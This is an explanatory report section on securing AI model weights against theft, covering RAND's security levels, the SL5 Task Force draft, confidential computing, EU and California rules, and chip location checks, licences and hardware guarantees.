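Providers can repair most of the weaknesses described above while the model is in use, but attackers keep what they have already collected. Anyone who recovered hidden reasoning in July can still train a model on it, and nobody can recall an open-weight student model after its developer has published it.

Leaked weights are worse, because the owner can't control the leaked copies. If researchers later discover that the model can help with some dangerous task, the owner can add a filter to its own service but not to the copies. A method of removing refusals that somebody invents in 2028 will work on a file that leaked in 2026.

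The owner therefore has to prevent every leak, and each additional site makes this harder. Suppose that each customer's installation has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 customers, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With five customers it is about 5%. Real installations are not independent, since a newly discovered flaw in one type of chip could expose all of them in the same week. An owner worried about a model's dangerous abilities can reduce the risk more by keeping the weights at a few guarded sites and letting customers query the model there than by improving the encryption at a hundred sites.

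## What do security standards, laws and chip proposals ask for?

The security a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it adds on encryption and access |
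|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encryption of the weights as far as practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | At least 256-bit encryption of stored weights, keys in a key management system, encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through interfaces that make copying hard |
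| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, no back-up way of retrieving keys |

Ordinary file encryption adds little protection beyond SL2, a level that doesn't cover insiders. The higher levels mostly concern the people and machines that handle the decrypted weights.

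RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing at SL4. The TEE must withstand physical attacks. It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and be the only place that stores it. It must also run only signed, audited code, which may output the model's answer but never the weights or the key.

Existing chips do not meet the condition on physical protection. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs lacked such protection, and TEE.fail has since broken the protections of the server processors those GPUs depend on. RAND asks for confidential computing only "when available", so a developer can follow the advice and still lack the protection RAND describes. The usual launch sequence also does not meet the condition on keys, because it relies on a key broker outside the model's TEE.

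SL4 also includes a defence that does not depend on encryption. Hardware, such as a cable with limited bandwidth, restricts how much data can leave the protected site. RAND suggests a limit of about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so copying all the weights would take 20 years.

A thief may not need the whole file, though. RAND warns that a copy with only four bits per weight can still work well, and that a quarter of some models might be enough for dangerous capabilities. If the two-terabyte model has a trillion weights, a four-bit copy is 500 gigabytes and a quarter of that is 125 gigabytes, which a thief could send out in 15 months. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the file's size.

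Such an output limit is hard to combine with running a popular chatbot. A service producing a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would output 126 terabytes of text a year, or 1,260 times the limit. Even if 100 sites shared the work, each would produce more than 12 times its limit. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about whether output limits were practical.

They disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. RAND presents the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a standard that auditors could use to certify a company.

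### Progress towards SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". SecurityWeek reported at the time that the necessary measures, including hardware that never lets decrypted weights out, could take five years to deploy.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI laboratories, data centre companies and government specialists, has since published a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its main example is a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and whose best model is more valuable for internal use than as a product. Such a laboratory can accept tight limits on outgoing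 data more easily than a company with millions of customers.

The draft moves the security boundary from the server to the accelerator. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts them only after blocking the host computer from the relevant part of its memory. When it has finished, it encrypts whatever has to leave before letting the host read that memory again. The keys stay in a secure part of the accelerator that the host cannot access. The links between accelerators carry encrypted data, and physical tamper protection covers the cores and memory that hold the decrypted weights.

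Current chips lack some of these features. The draft requires an accelerator to protect itself, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the host's processor to isolate its memory and check its code.

They also describe "composition attacks", which combine several approved operations to steal data. For example, an accelerator might have one approved program that copies numbers between areas of its memory and another that sends the contents of one area to the host. Each is harmless when used properly, but someone who can choose their order and inputs could copy the weights into the outgoing area and send them to the host. Signing the two programs separately doesn't prevent this. The accelerator would have to check the whole sequence, as the 2024 research design Ascend-CC does, or accept only larger programs that somebody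 has verified cannot leak data in any combination.

New security features take years to design into a chip, so a laboratory that wants them in 2028 has to persuade its suppliers well before then, possibly before it has a model that needs them.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that engineers could build SL5 sites now with proven technology, if the sites only run finished models. The sites would use data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and mathematically verified designs for the most critical parts. They would have fixed software, few connections and very restricted access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is compatible with the Task Force's later date, because a laboratory that is still training and studying models has to change its software all the time.

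There is little public information about which security levels the laboratories have reached. Anthropic describes confidential inference as one component of its effort to protect Claude against the kinds of attackers RAND describes, but this description doesn't show which level the company has reached. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the Task Force's draft, which notes that this doesn't imply they endorse all of it. The Task Force aims to make SL5 possible in two or three years, which suggests that its members don't think any laboratory has reached it yet.

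### Legal duties and voluntary standards

Neither RAND's levels nor the Task Force's draft is binding. The think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) found in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that there was no security standard specifically for AI data centres, and recommended writing one. General standards leave gaps. For example, chips give off faint electromagnetic signals that can reveal what they are computing, but existing standards rarely call for enough shielding outside classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

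A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, on a RAND standard for SL3, and on a framework from CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. NIST has also released a first public draft of its own guidance, SP 800-239. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as an analysis with recommendations. The guidance is voluntary unless a contract or a later regulation makes it compulsory.

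The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as having "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not specify which technology to use, so it does not itself require confidential computing.

A separate Code of Practice gives companies a way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. A developer can therefore protect its weights differently from the Code and still be within the law, but it must be able to justify its approach. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has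 had the power to enforce the rules, including by requesting information or recalling a model.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not require encryption or confidential computing, but a developer that promises either in its framework is legally obliged to keep that promise. This may lead developers with cautious lawyers to promise less.

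US federal rules in 2026 have dealt more with access to chips than with protecting weights. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Such a rule indirectly affects the use of stolen models, because a thief needs chips to run them.

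### Location checks

Encrypting a model's weights controls who can read that model. Some policymakers want to put controls in the chip instead, so that the controls apply no matter which model the chip runs.

The US Chip Security Act is the proposal closest to becoming law. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass that package, which it has done every year for half a century.

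The bill allows several methods, including inspections of data centres, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that signals are the hardest method to evade and, according to a September study, the cheapest.

One way of using signals depends on timing. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip d kilometres away needs at least

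t = 2d ÷ 300 milliseconds

to reply. Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and smugglers have taken the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. The reply can't arrive in less than 16.7 milliseconds. If it arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server.

A slow reply proves much less, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away but can't make it seem nearer. The check therefore needs enough servers that an honest owner's chip is always close to one of them. The chip's identity key must also stay secret, because a smuggler who extracted it could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to reply in the chip's place.

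The semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Infobae reported no confirmation from NVIDIA. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This deployment weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show that the software can catch a smuggler who tries to deceive it.

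The Act would only provide a way to locate chips. If a chip were found in the wrong country, the government could investigate the buyer and stop further sales, but it couldn't switch the chip off.

### Expiring licences for chips

Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a similar scheme, in which chip licences would expire.

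A simple version could use the same signatures as attestation. The chip leaves the factory with the licence issuer's public key fixed in its circuits. Every month the issuer signs a licence containing the chip's identity, a licence serial number and the amount of work the chip may do. The chip checks the signature, rejects any serial number it has already used, and counts down as it computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until a new licence arrives. If smugglers take the chip just after a renewal, they get a month's work from it and then need the issuer's approval. Because the chip counts work instead of days, they can't extend the licence by stopping a clock.

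When a chip licence expires, the customer can no longer use the hardware for anything, whereas an expired model licence from a developer blocks only that model. But a valid chip licence does not stop its holder from running a stolen model.

### Flexible guarantees

Petrie and colleagues (2025) proposed a more ambitious system, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor would sit next to the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and check the chip's work against a set of rules. The system's overseers could change the rules later by an agreed procedure, so governments wouldn't have to settle them all before the chip is manufactured.

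For example, a rule could allow the chip to load only models signed by developers on an approved list. This works without encrypting the weights, because the chip can check a signature on a readable file. But a thief could run that file on any other chip. If the owner also encrypts the weights and gives the key only to chips with the secure processor, the thief can't get around the rule by switching chips.

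| Control | Which model runs | Who runs it | Where it runs | Needs encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model key released only to approved chips | Controls that model only | Yes, through the key policy | Only if the owner ties chips to places | Yes |
| Location check | No | No | Detects the place but cannot stop the chip | No |
| Expiring chip licence | No | Yes, if the issuer checks the holder | Only together with a location check | No |
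| Flexible guarantee | Yes, with a suitable rule | Yes, with a suitable rule | Only together with a location check | No, except to keep the model off other chips |

Flexible guarantees would control the most but are also the hardest to build. The secure processor has to interpret the AI chip's activity well enough to enforce a rule. It can check a signature fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble distinguishing a long calculation that trains a dangerous model from one that forecasts the weather. The enclosure also has to withstand an owner with years of physical access. RAND's SL4 condition requires the same protection, which commercial GPUs lack.

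### Who holds the keys

Whoever can refuse a chip licence has great power. A government could use it to shut down a political opponent's company or pressure another country, and a chipmaker could use it against a competitor. Someone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips. A model owner who relies on encryption has less power than a chip licensor, because the owner can withhold only its own model. But the chipmaker still holds the root key used to certify every chip, so it could lock a customer out of all protected models by revoking that customer's certificates.

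Five institutions could each hold a share of the signing key, with any three able to issue a licence, so that no single government or company could shut anyone out alone. The institutions would have to be independent in practice, which five agencies of one government would not be. Three of them together could still stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. The designers could instead let chips run until three institutions sign an order to stop, but a smuggler could then keep a chip running by cutting it off from the network. Licences that expire without renewal work better against smugglers but are easier to abuse than licences that continue by default, however the keys are divided.

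Foreign buyers have reason to worry about chips that Washington could switch off. elsiejang1 points out that US policy promotes the export of American chips, models and software together to allied countries. A health ministry that depends on monthly approval from Washington might prefer a slower chip that nobody can switch off, and each such sale would leave more of the world's computing outside the controls. Supporters can offer allies a share of the signing key, or limit the hardware to reporting its location. The second offer seems more likely to reassure them, since nobody could order such a chip to stop. Buyers would still have to trust the manufacturer that the chip had no hidden off switch, or inspect the design.

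Encryption and licensing do little to control models that developers have already published, and RAND's levels don't cover those models. A flexible guarantee could in principle block a published model by matching the file's fingerprint, but changing one weight changes the fingerprint. A list of permitted models would be harder to evade, but it would also block every student or researcher whose model was not on it. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers without these controls. Chip licences could still limit large-scale use, because serving a published model to millions of people takes many advanced chips.

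If attackers break these controls through a flaw in circuits that the manufacturer can't change, as with the secret seed in AMD's Milan processors, no update will repair the chips already sold. A key broker can refuse future requests from that generation, but this also cuts off honest customers who own it. A chip licence is harder to enforce after such a break, because an owner who has broken the licence check can run the chip indefinitely, whatever the issuer decides. AI chips lose much of their value within several years, so the damage from one broken generation fades as faster chips replace it. This is less true of encrypted weights than of controls on computing power, because a model stolen through one broken chip will run on every later one.
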